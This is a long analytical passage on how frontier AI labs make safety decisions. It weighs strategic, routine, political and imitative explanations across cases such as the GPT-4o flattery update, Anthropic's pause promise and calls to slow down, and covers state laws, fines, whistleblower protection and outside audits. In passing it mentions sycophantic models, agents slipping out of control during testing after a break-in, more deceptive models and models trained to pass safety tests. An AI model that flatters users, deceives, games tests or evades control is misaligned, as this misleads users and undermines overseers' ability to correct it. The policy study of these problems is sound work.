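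Whether a speed limit protects the leading lab depends on which models it covers. In an invented example, every lab takes six months to build a new model, and the second lab is three months behind the first. If a rule adds a two-month wait for both, the leader stays three months ahead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the leader finishes its next model after eight months. The follower starts three months later but doesn't have to wait, so it finishes after nine, and the lead shrinks to one month. The waiting period Anthropic has adopted for itself is of this second kind. A company trying to keep its lead would be much better off with a law that made every lab wait.

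Amodei's other positions mostly count against the charge. A company seeking protection would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits if it complies, but he opposed both provisions. In 2025 he also campaigned against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Lighter rules would help most startups, but one about to become a serious competitor would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up.

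Some of Amodei's requests would burden other companies more than Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports, which would tighten control over the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can obtain. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both policies may be good for security, but supporting them is poor evidence that Anthropic would accept a burdensome rule for itself.

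Anthropic's leaked draft bill is more damaging. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a company circulating a bill shows what it would accept, and that Anthropic seemed comfortable with a compromise he found unacceptable. Cimino replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic eventually wanted. Both could be right, since a company may open with a weak draft because it wants a weak law or because it thinks a strong one has no chance of passing.

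The other three labs' lobbying is less consistent with their leaders' public statements, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found. There is therefore more reason to doubt those leaders' September endorsements than Amodei's essay, especially since two of the three leaders promised nothing.

### Pressure from staff

Employees had made their views unusually clear, and not only in the July letter. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, so their leaders had good reason to listen.

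But Amodei had signed the letter, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Because executives and staff signed the same letter, it is hard to say who was putting pressure on whom. The 394 signatories at OpenAI were also only about 9 percent of its employees. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave in November 2023, but nobody has reported a similar threat over the pace of AI development.

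Staff pressure is also a poor explanation for which leaders endorsed the essay. The Next Web named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the signatories' employers. Musk replied first although his company was not on that list, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not among the leaders who endorsed the essay that day. Staff probably made it easier for Amodei and Altman to speak and may have helped persuade them, but there is no sign that they forced either to speak.

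### Leaders following one another

Nine hours is too short for a large company to work out a new policy, so each leader must either have held the view already or have endorsed it without much deliberation. Altman had held it since at least July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August. Pachocki then wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace", and *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the passage six days before Amodei's essay.

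Altman did copy one specific thing, Amodei's commitment on evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he called the commitment a great idea and said that OpenAI would "do the same". This is better evidence of imitation than the general agreement, because it concerns a particular practice, which OpenAI later adopted.

Musk and Hassabis are harder to judge. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Musk founded xAI the same year, so his signature was a poor guide to his actions. Hassabis replied after three competitors had already spoken, when silence would have made Google DeepMind look like the one lab that objected. Reputational herding predicts that someone in that position would agree whatever he privately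 believed, and would use cautious wording, as Hassabis did.

A leader who joined the calls for a slowdown for protection should lose interest once agreement becomes a disadvantage, and Trump's rejection of the idea soon tested this. Grech observed on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since. OpenAI did so that same day when it warned about the industry's speed, so the criticism fits Musk better than Altman.

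Amodei has described imitation as part of his strategy. When a new recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This combines competition for staff with the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. Mowshowitz likes the effect but warns that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. Those companies would then be copying on bad information, as in a cascade.

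### What the labs gave up

Anthropic has made the largest sacrifices in response to its own call. It delayed training its next model, which is now due to start in January, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones.

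Moving senior researchers is probably better evidence of conviction than the delay, because they are scarce and the company will still be giving up their other work after January. The timing of the announcement makes the delay look slightly less generous. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so the news could not have lowered the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares, and the share price rose after the announcement.

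The break-in and the test results could just as easily explain OpenAI's biggest sacrifices, the August pause and the shelved model. Altman also said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay could be a major sacrifice, or OpenAI may have wanted it anyway and found safety a good reason to give. The company went on to release two more GPT-6 models that month and GPT-6.2 in November.

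The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, the process he wants to limit. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. New releases do not strictly contradict the September statements, since Amodei had said that pacing would still allow technical progress. But that definition makes it hard for outsiders to show that a lab has failed to pace itself.

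The labs have made no binding commitments to one another. The closest they have come is the September accord, but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

### Wanting a rule for everyone

A company can sincerely believe in slowing down without being willing to do it alone, contrary to what Sacks's dare assumes. People can sincerely vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because their own contribution would cost them a lot and pay for very little. Likewise, in the two-lab game, a lab that prefers a joint pause to a race may still do worse by pausing alone. Anthropic had set similar conditions before the September essay. Scientific American reported that the company proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, but said that the leading labs would have to take part and show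 credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine, and said that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

The reply defends the labs against the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not show that they are sincere, since a company that wanted only credit for calling for a slowdown could use the same argument. A sincere company should behave differently from one that wants only credit when a step requires little sacrifice or when a rule would hurt it. It should take small precautions alone and larger ones if its competitors must do the same. Anthropic's waiting periods of 14 days by itself and 60 to 90 under a law that applies to everyone fit this pattern. A sincere company should also accept inspection, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to do.

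A harder test would be a bill that made the leading lab wait while a follower caught up. Anthropic could lose most of its lead under such a law, and its lobbyists would have to decide whether to support it.

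## How well each explanation predicts the seven cases

No law has yet tested Anthropic's sincerity by making it wait while a follower catches up, but the seven cases allow a rough comparison of the four explanations. In the table, "expected" means the opposite of the deciding fact would have surprised an analyst who relied on the explanation. "Compatible" means the explanation allows either the fact or its opposite, and "contradicted" means it implies the opposite. A sharp break after a crisis counts as compatible with momentum because Allison allowed for such breaks but could not say what form they would take.

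| Case | Deciding fact | Strategy | Momentum | Politics | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Google's response | Google reversed course when a rival succeeded, not when its own factions changed | Expected | Compatible | Contradicted | Compatible |
| Altman's removal and return | The directors acted once three departures gave his critics a majority | Contradicted | Contradicted | Expected | Contradicted |
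| Safety frameworks | At least seven companies published in the three months around the Paris deadline | Compatible | Compatible | Contradicted | Expected |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Launch reviews had no test for flattery, though Anthropic had built one in 2022 | Compatible | Expected | Compatible | Contradicted |
| Anthropic's pause promise | Anthropic dropped it without a crisis, as expensive thresholds came closer | Expected | Contradicted | Compatible | Compatible |
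| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly in tests soon after the break-in, and OpenAI lost little by shelving it | Expected | Compatible | Compatible | Contradicted |
| Calls to slow down | Leaders asked for limits on everyone and took much smaller steps alone | Expected | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

In the table, politics fails on the frameworks because the balance of power inside seven companies is unlikely to have shifted in the same three months. Strategy fails on Altman's removal because the directors' votes had changed but his alleged conduct had not. Momentum predicts his return but not his removal. The table omits OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers because the public evidence doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

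Strategy predicts best in four rows, and momentum, imitation and politics in one each, but a different choice of facts could change this ranking. Each row's deciding fact is the one that best separates the explanations, so most rows were bound to have a single best explanation. Google answered ChatGPT with a chatbot it had been refining for years, as momentum would predict, and Altman promised to "do the same" as Amodei on outside evaluators, as imitation would predict. If the table used those two facts instead, strategy, momentum and imitation would each predict best in two rows and politics in one.

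### The pattern by kind of decision

Each explanation seems to predict different kinds of decision best. Imitation does best on adopting a policy document, momentum on missing a fault before launch, and politics on settling who has authority. Strategy does best on wording a commitment, timing a release and withholding a model. But five of these six kinds contain only one case (the exception is wording, which covers the pause promise and the calls to slow down), so the pattern mostly restates the individual results. Smaller episodes from the same years provide a better test.

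The result for policy documents is fairly well supported, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both added compliance frameworks in response to new laws. The biggest exception is Anthropic's original policy, which had no predecessor to copy, though Tolbert and Zucker would have expected the first adopter to have its own reasons.

The strategy model is better at explaining why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause than how it did so. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, and said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would also have attracted much less criticism, so a lab concerned only with its freedom and reputation would probably have chosen them. Adding a reputation for candour to Anthropic's goals would make the strategy model fit, but the model is hard to refute if another goal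 can always be added.

The most awkward exception concerns withholding a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this designation led the company to expand its safety tests and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A threshold written in advance had triggered a slowdown, as the momentum model would predict. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may be the first time a lab has publicly held back a model over its hacking abilities. The rule delayed Astra's release by weeks but did not stop it.

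Another delay fits strategy better. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, one that anyone could download and run, to test it further in high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as saying "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update in a day, but it could not recall a model that people had downloaded. A company that weighs consequences should be more careful when it cannot undo a mistake.

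Bard is the worst exception to momentum's account of missed faults, because Google's testers found serious problems before the launch and the company went ahead. Strategy explains the faults that leaders knew about and accepted, while momentum explains the ones nobody was measuring. The Hugging Face break-in is a second example of an unmeasured fault. OpenAI disclosed afterward that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models could use tools.

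Ordinary releases are also poor evidence for strategy. In September 2026 OpenAI was releasing models at what Gangwar called "breakneck speed", and a company in the habit of frequent releases needs no special reason for the next one. Google's merger of its two laboratories is the exception to the political explanation, because Pichai had the authority to impose it.

Leaders' attention may separate the cases better than the kind of decision does, as Krasner thought it did for presidents. The flattery and the late system cards both occurred while leaders were focused on something else, whereas Google's response to ChatGPT and Anthropic's pause promise had the chief executive's full attention. Astra's slowdown in August is again the exception, because OpenAI's leaders were watching closely and the written threshold still mattered.

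### Forecasts from the month before

The economist Milton Friedman argued that rational models are worth keeping if they predict accurately, even if they describe reality badly. Allison replied that Friedman had not given enough evidence that they predict accurately, according to LibreTexts' *Criticisms of The Essence of Decision*. The next table applies Friedman's standard to all four models. For each model, it gives the forecast an observer would most naturally make using only that model and public information.

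| Case and month of forecast | Strategy | Momentum | Politics | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot, November 2022 | Google waits until a rival succeeds | Google waits | Google waits, since the advocates of release have left | Google waits, since Meta's chatbot attracted little interest |
| Altman, October 2023 | He stays | He stays | He is at risk if his critics have a majority | He stays |
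| Frameworks, January 2025 | A few appear, from labs that want to shape laws | Few appear | They appear on scattered dates | Nearly every signatory publishes by the summit |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | An update increases daily use | An update passes the usual tests | The product team gets its way | OpenAI adopts its rivals' tests, including one for flattery |
| Pause promise, January 2026 | Anthropic weakens it before it becomes expensive | It stays | It weakens if its critics run the revision | Anthropic recasts some duties as advice to the industry, as Google DeepMind had |
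| GPT-6.1 Astra, August 2026 | Release, unless the tests look dangerous | Release in October | Release, since several safety leaders have left | Release |
| Calls to slow down, August 2026 | Leaders ask for a rule that binds everyone | Anthropic keeps saying that it need not slow down | Leaders move towards their staff's letter | Silence until one leader speaks |

The pause promise was the easiest to forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had added its own competitor clause the previous April. Semafor noted that, shortly before the change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. Williams and Freund wrote afterwards that they had already thought a pause unlikely. But an observer could not have predicted from strategy alone whether Anthropic would change the promise or keep it and use its exception.

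The outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra was much harder to predict. In August 2026, the news about OpenAI gave reasons to expect either a release or a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was preparing for an expected sale of shares and had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and two other senior figures who had led safety or alignment work. An observer who counted factions within the company would have forecast a release. But the same article quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that even more researchers would leave without a pause. Zeff's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called the outcome a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, and rare events are hard to forecast with any of the explanations.

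August was also a fairly clean test of strategy against imitation, because the break-in had changed OpenAI's incentives more than its rivals'. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and accepted monitoring that it expected to add roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI made its changes without waiting for its peers, which counts against imitation.

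That statement from Anthropic would have misled anyone using organizational momentum to forecast Amodei's September essay. Strategy offered better clues. Axios had described labs in July as unable to slow down on their own, and The Next Web reported that Amodei had suggested an agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could halt dangerous releases.

Strategy therefore predicts two cases well, the pause promise and the calls to slow down. For Google and GPT-6.1 Astra, it gives only a conditional prediction, and the condition was the hard part to foresee. Imitation correctly predicts the rush of frameworks but predicts too many, since eight of the twenty Seoul signatories never published a full one. Politics predicts Altman's removal only if the observer knows what Sutskever thought, which he was hiding.

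### What seven famous cases leave out

All seven cases became well known because something changed, so the sample is biased against momentum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three labs made 144 important decisions over four years, and that 130 of them continued existing practice. A forecaster who always predicted "no change" would be right 90 percent of the time but would miss most of the seven cases.

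Adding these silent decisions would raise momentum's score, but by less than that figure suggests. Strategy would also predict most of the 130, because releasing a finished model is usually in a lab's interest. A non-decision favours momentum only if the incentives changed and the lab did nothing, as when Anthropic kept its old policy for a year after Karnofsky began pushing to replace it. Imitation's score would probably fall, because labs ignore most of what their rivals do and nobody reports those cases. The effect on politics is unknown, because a safety measure that a manager discourages before any meeting leaves almost no trace. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power often works this way, by keeping a proposal off the agenda.

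The sample is also narrow. Four of the seven cases centre on OpenAI and two on Anthropic, and none concerns a decision by a Chinese lab. Chinese labs answer to a government that can make binding demands, so including DeepSeek or Alibaba might well raise the score for coercive pressure. The last two cases both followed the Hugging Face break-in, so they are not fully independent.

A more serious problem for the strategy model is the source of its evidence. In three of the four cases where it predicts better than the other explanations, the evidence comes largely from the labs: Anthropic's explanation of its policy, OpenAI's explanation of the shelved model, and the leaders' essays and posts. Such statements would favour the strategy model even if it were wrong. In the fourth case, Google's reversal, the evidence comes mainly from leaked documents and outside reporting.

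### Rivals or stages of one decision?

The three explanations may be compatible. Collier (2011) described process tracing, a method of testing explanations against the detailed history of a case, for explanations that exclude one another. In a 2019 addendum, he endorsed Sherry Zaks's argument that explanations can relate in four ways: they can exclude, coincide with, agree with or include one another. In the Bard case, for example, strategy, momentum and imitation each explain a different part of Google's response.

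The cases do not follow a fixed sequence in which strategy or outside pressure raises a question, politics settles it and routine carries out the decision. Politics explains both Altman's firing and his return five days later, and researchers had written the main ideas of the safety frameworks before governments asked for them. An analyst who instead chose which explanation applied to each stage after seeing the result could account for any outcome.

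The explanations conflict when they imply different answers about what would have changed the outcome. Under the momentum explanation, a sycophancy score in the launch review would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. Under a strategy explanation in which OpenAI put getting people to come back above almost everything else, managers would have launched it anyway. OpenAI later added such a score and released a model that was much less flattering, which slightly favours the momentum explanation.

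### Four predictions for 2027

New state laws will change the labs' incentives in 2027. California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Large developers must register with New York by 1 January, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its yearly outside audits begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

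A federal law is harder to predict. In September, Basu (2026) called agreement on one "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) were reporting in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. The following predictions assume that no federal law requires the step in question, and the probabilities are rough judgements.

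1. **By 30 June 2027, a frontier lab other than Anthropic will delay a training run or release by at least four weeks without an incident or failed test of its own.** Imitation predicts this, with Anthropic's six-week delay as the example to follow. Strategy predicts that no lab will do it unless its rivals are bound too, and momentum also predicts no delay. Politics predicts one only where safety staff have recently gained the authority to stop work. OpenAI has said it will develop voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support, which makes a joint delay a little easier. Probability: 15 percent.

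2. **By 30 September 2027, OpenAI's safety framework will include dated public goals like those in Anthropic's roadmap.** OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and existing laws do not require such goals. Imitation predicts that OpenAI will adopt them. Strategy predicts that it will avoid giving critics a list of deadlines to check, and momentum that it will keep the old format. Under politics, the answer depends on whether safety staff control the revision. Probability: 25 percent.

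3. **By 1 December 2027, at least two large labs will have published independent audits of their compliance with their own safety frameworks.** Strategy predicts early audits from labs that expect good results and want credit for them. Momentum predicts at most one, from Anthropic, whose policy already calls for a yearly outside review of its main procedural commitments. Imitation predicts either none or several close together, and politics predicts them only where a board or safety team can overrule managers who would rather wait. Probability: 35 percent.

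4. **By 31 December 2027, OpenAI will have released a flagship model that its own system card shows to be clearly more deceptive than the model it replaced.** Strategy predicts a release if OpenAI has fallen behind and has enough computers to serve new customers. Momentum predicts that the company will withhold the model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Politics predicts a release if the safety team has lost influence, and imitation predicts one if rivals have released similar models without much criticism. Probability: 20 percent.

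## What each explanation implies for governing labs

The strategy model favours fines, the momentum model favours mandatory tests, the politics model favours protection for employees who object, and the imitation model favours professional standards. The laws now in force or about to take effect include some of all four.

### The laws and the price of breaking them

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

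| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and registration with a new state office | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
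| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states reserve their strictest duties for companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The strictest European duties start at a tenth as many operations. Because the AI Act states these duties very broadly, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to meet them.

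Neither state bars a company from releasing a dangerous model. A company that publishes a framework, follows it and reports honestly meets the main requirements, even if the framework allows risks that most people would reject.

### Raising the cost of unsafe decisions

If labs act strategically, a rule should make the unsafe choice cost more than it earns and bind competitors too, so that no lab loses by obeying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would earn an extra $40 million by skipping a required step and releasing a model two weeks early, with a 50 percent chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to change the lab's decision.

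SB 53's penalties fall far short of this. The smallest company subject to its strictest duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for one violation. The European maximum is about eleven days' revenue. American legislators had considered larger penalties. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines at up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, and 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Legislators cut SB 53's top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

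A lawsuit can cost much more. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, using older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may have been of little use, because it treats a loss of control as a critical incident only in narrow circumstances, such as when the loss causes death or injury. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, as well as restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, or $5 billion if it counted one violation by each defendant for every customer misled and there were a million such customers.

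California also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the company's reply that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI announced many of those safeguards before the state sued, so they are not evidence that the suit worked, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected to be sued.

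A 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills offers better evidence. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. If labs respond similarly, California's suit could influence Anthropic and Google as much as OpenAI.

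But a fine can weaken a sense of obligation. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after the fine was dropped. A small fine might turn a lab's safety duty into an ordinary business expense. And if a lab breaks a rule because nobody is running the right test, a larger fine will not help until someone notices that the test is missing.

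Members of Congress have proposed rules that would limit every American lab. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and, like Amodei's plan, let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

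Liability deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay. Liability is therefore a poor tool for preventing the worst disasters, which is a reason to prefer rules that apply before harm occurs. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and labs might release several new generations of models in that time.

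### Tests, records and stop points

A good rule for a lab that runs on habit specifies a test, who runs it, what record they keep and what result stops a launch. After the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its reviews, and its next major model was much less flattering.

SB 53 should correct the bad routine of releasing a model before publishing its safety documentation. A large developer now has to publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. Delays like those over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 could now bring a fine. The law exempts access that a company gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might argue that this exemption covers an "experimental" public release, but the argument would not be very convincing.

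California requires companies to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reason for weakening theirs in 2025. However, California lets companies choose their own tests and pass marks. New York's new oversight office could set more specific requirements, because the RAISE Act gives it broad power to make rules.

Studies of surgical checklists give mixed evidence on whether required checks work. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. But in 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals after the province had pressed them all to adopt checklists. The hospitals almost always reported using the lists, but a ticked box does not show that a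 surgical team stopped to talk. A lab could likewise record a required test as complete without giving it serious attention.

A strategic lab can also get around a test by training a model to pass it, or by setting a stop point so high that no model reaches it. Tests also become outdated, so writing today's list into law would mostly protect the public against older dangers. Legislatures would do better to require labs to have stop points and let a regulator update the tests.

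### People who can object

If internal politics determines what a lab does, outsiders should strengthen the people most likely to object. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If one of them shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

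This protection has large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee in Tomek Korbak's position would therefore have a stronger claim under SB 53 after writing to the attorney general than after writing to METR, which was better placed to understand the technical details.

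Protecting whistleblowers may also not be enough without rewarding them. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them. Most of the whistleblowers who were publicly named said they then lost their jobs or were given different duties. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. A lab researcher with valuable shares has more to lose than most of these employees did.

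Giving someone formal responsibility can help too. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Employers that made specific staff or committees responsible for results had broader gains in the diversity of their managers than those that relied on training. By the same logic, labs should name a safety officer who can delay a release and who reports directly to the board. Existing laws mostly leave such arrangements to the companies.

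The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside the labs. Unlike a safety officer, these evaluators would not depend on the chief executive for their jobs, and they could give directors the independent information that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. But strengthening dissenters achieves little when nobody dissents. Anthropic's board voted unanimously to end the pause promise, so no whistleblower law would have changed the result.

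### Standards and the labs others copy

If imitation explains lab decisions, it makes sense to persuade the most respected labs to adopt a good practice, then make it part of what the profession considers competent work. This approach takes the fewest resources, but so far it has led labs to produce documents more reliably than to change their testing and security. Other labs can also follow when the respected ones abandon a practice.

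The American chemical industry's experience is discouraging. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of conduct for members. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. They blamed the lack of sanctions for members who ignored the code.

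Self-regulation worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. In 1994 Joseph Rees credited the institute with large improvements in safety, and thought it worked partly because a government regulator backed it. Utilities also knew that one company's accident could shut down the whole industry. The Hugging Face break-in may have given AI labs a similar worry about each other's accidents, but they have no industry inspectorate with comparable authority.

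### Rules that companies help to write

The state laws that passed mirror what leading companies already did. According to CSIS, California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York dropped the same requirement, along with a ban on releasing high-risk models. No current bill in the CSIS comparison includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

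Lobbying explains some of this, but CSIS also found the same companies, academics and campaigners involved in several of the texts. For instance, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Legislatures can copy one another for the same reasons companies do, and New York moved quickly towards California's version once it existed.

A law that copies good practice can still be useful, because it binds companies that never adopted the practice and makes it harder for leading labs to abandon it. But it requires little change from the labs whose practice it copies.

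Companies can also influence a law after it passes. *Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, shows how American employers' own idea of compliance became part of employment law. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but said little about what compliance required. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as protection against lawsuits. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

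The same process could affect SB 53, because a company writes the framework it must obey. A lab that promises outside testing and skips it can face a fine, while a lab that promises only to "consider" outside testing probably cannot. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer. This incentive is weak because the fines are small, but the publicity around a lawsuit strengthens it.

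California's case against OpenAI shows that officials don't have to accept compliance that exists only on paper. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the case, and the court has not ruled. If the judge treats the existence of a framework as good evidence of care, Edelman's account will apply to AI too.

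A regulator that sets the standard itself can also resist this. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in urging the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Anthropic's leaked draft bill took a different approach. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

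### Outside review before release

Suppose a law barred labs from releasing a frontier model until an independent reviewer had tested it and reported to a regulator. Existing rules require less. California and New York only make companies disclose how far outsiders took part. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The European code calls for outside evaluation but exempts companies if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they can't find suitable experts. The six companies in September's White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that this commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

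A strategic lab would look for the most lenient reviewer. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The AI law should therefore let the regulator assign reviewers and pay them from a common fund. A strategic lab might also call a new model a minor update, so the regulator should decide what counts as new.

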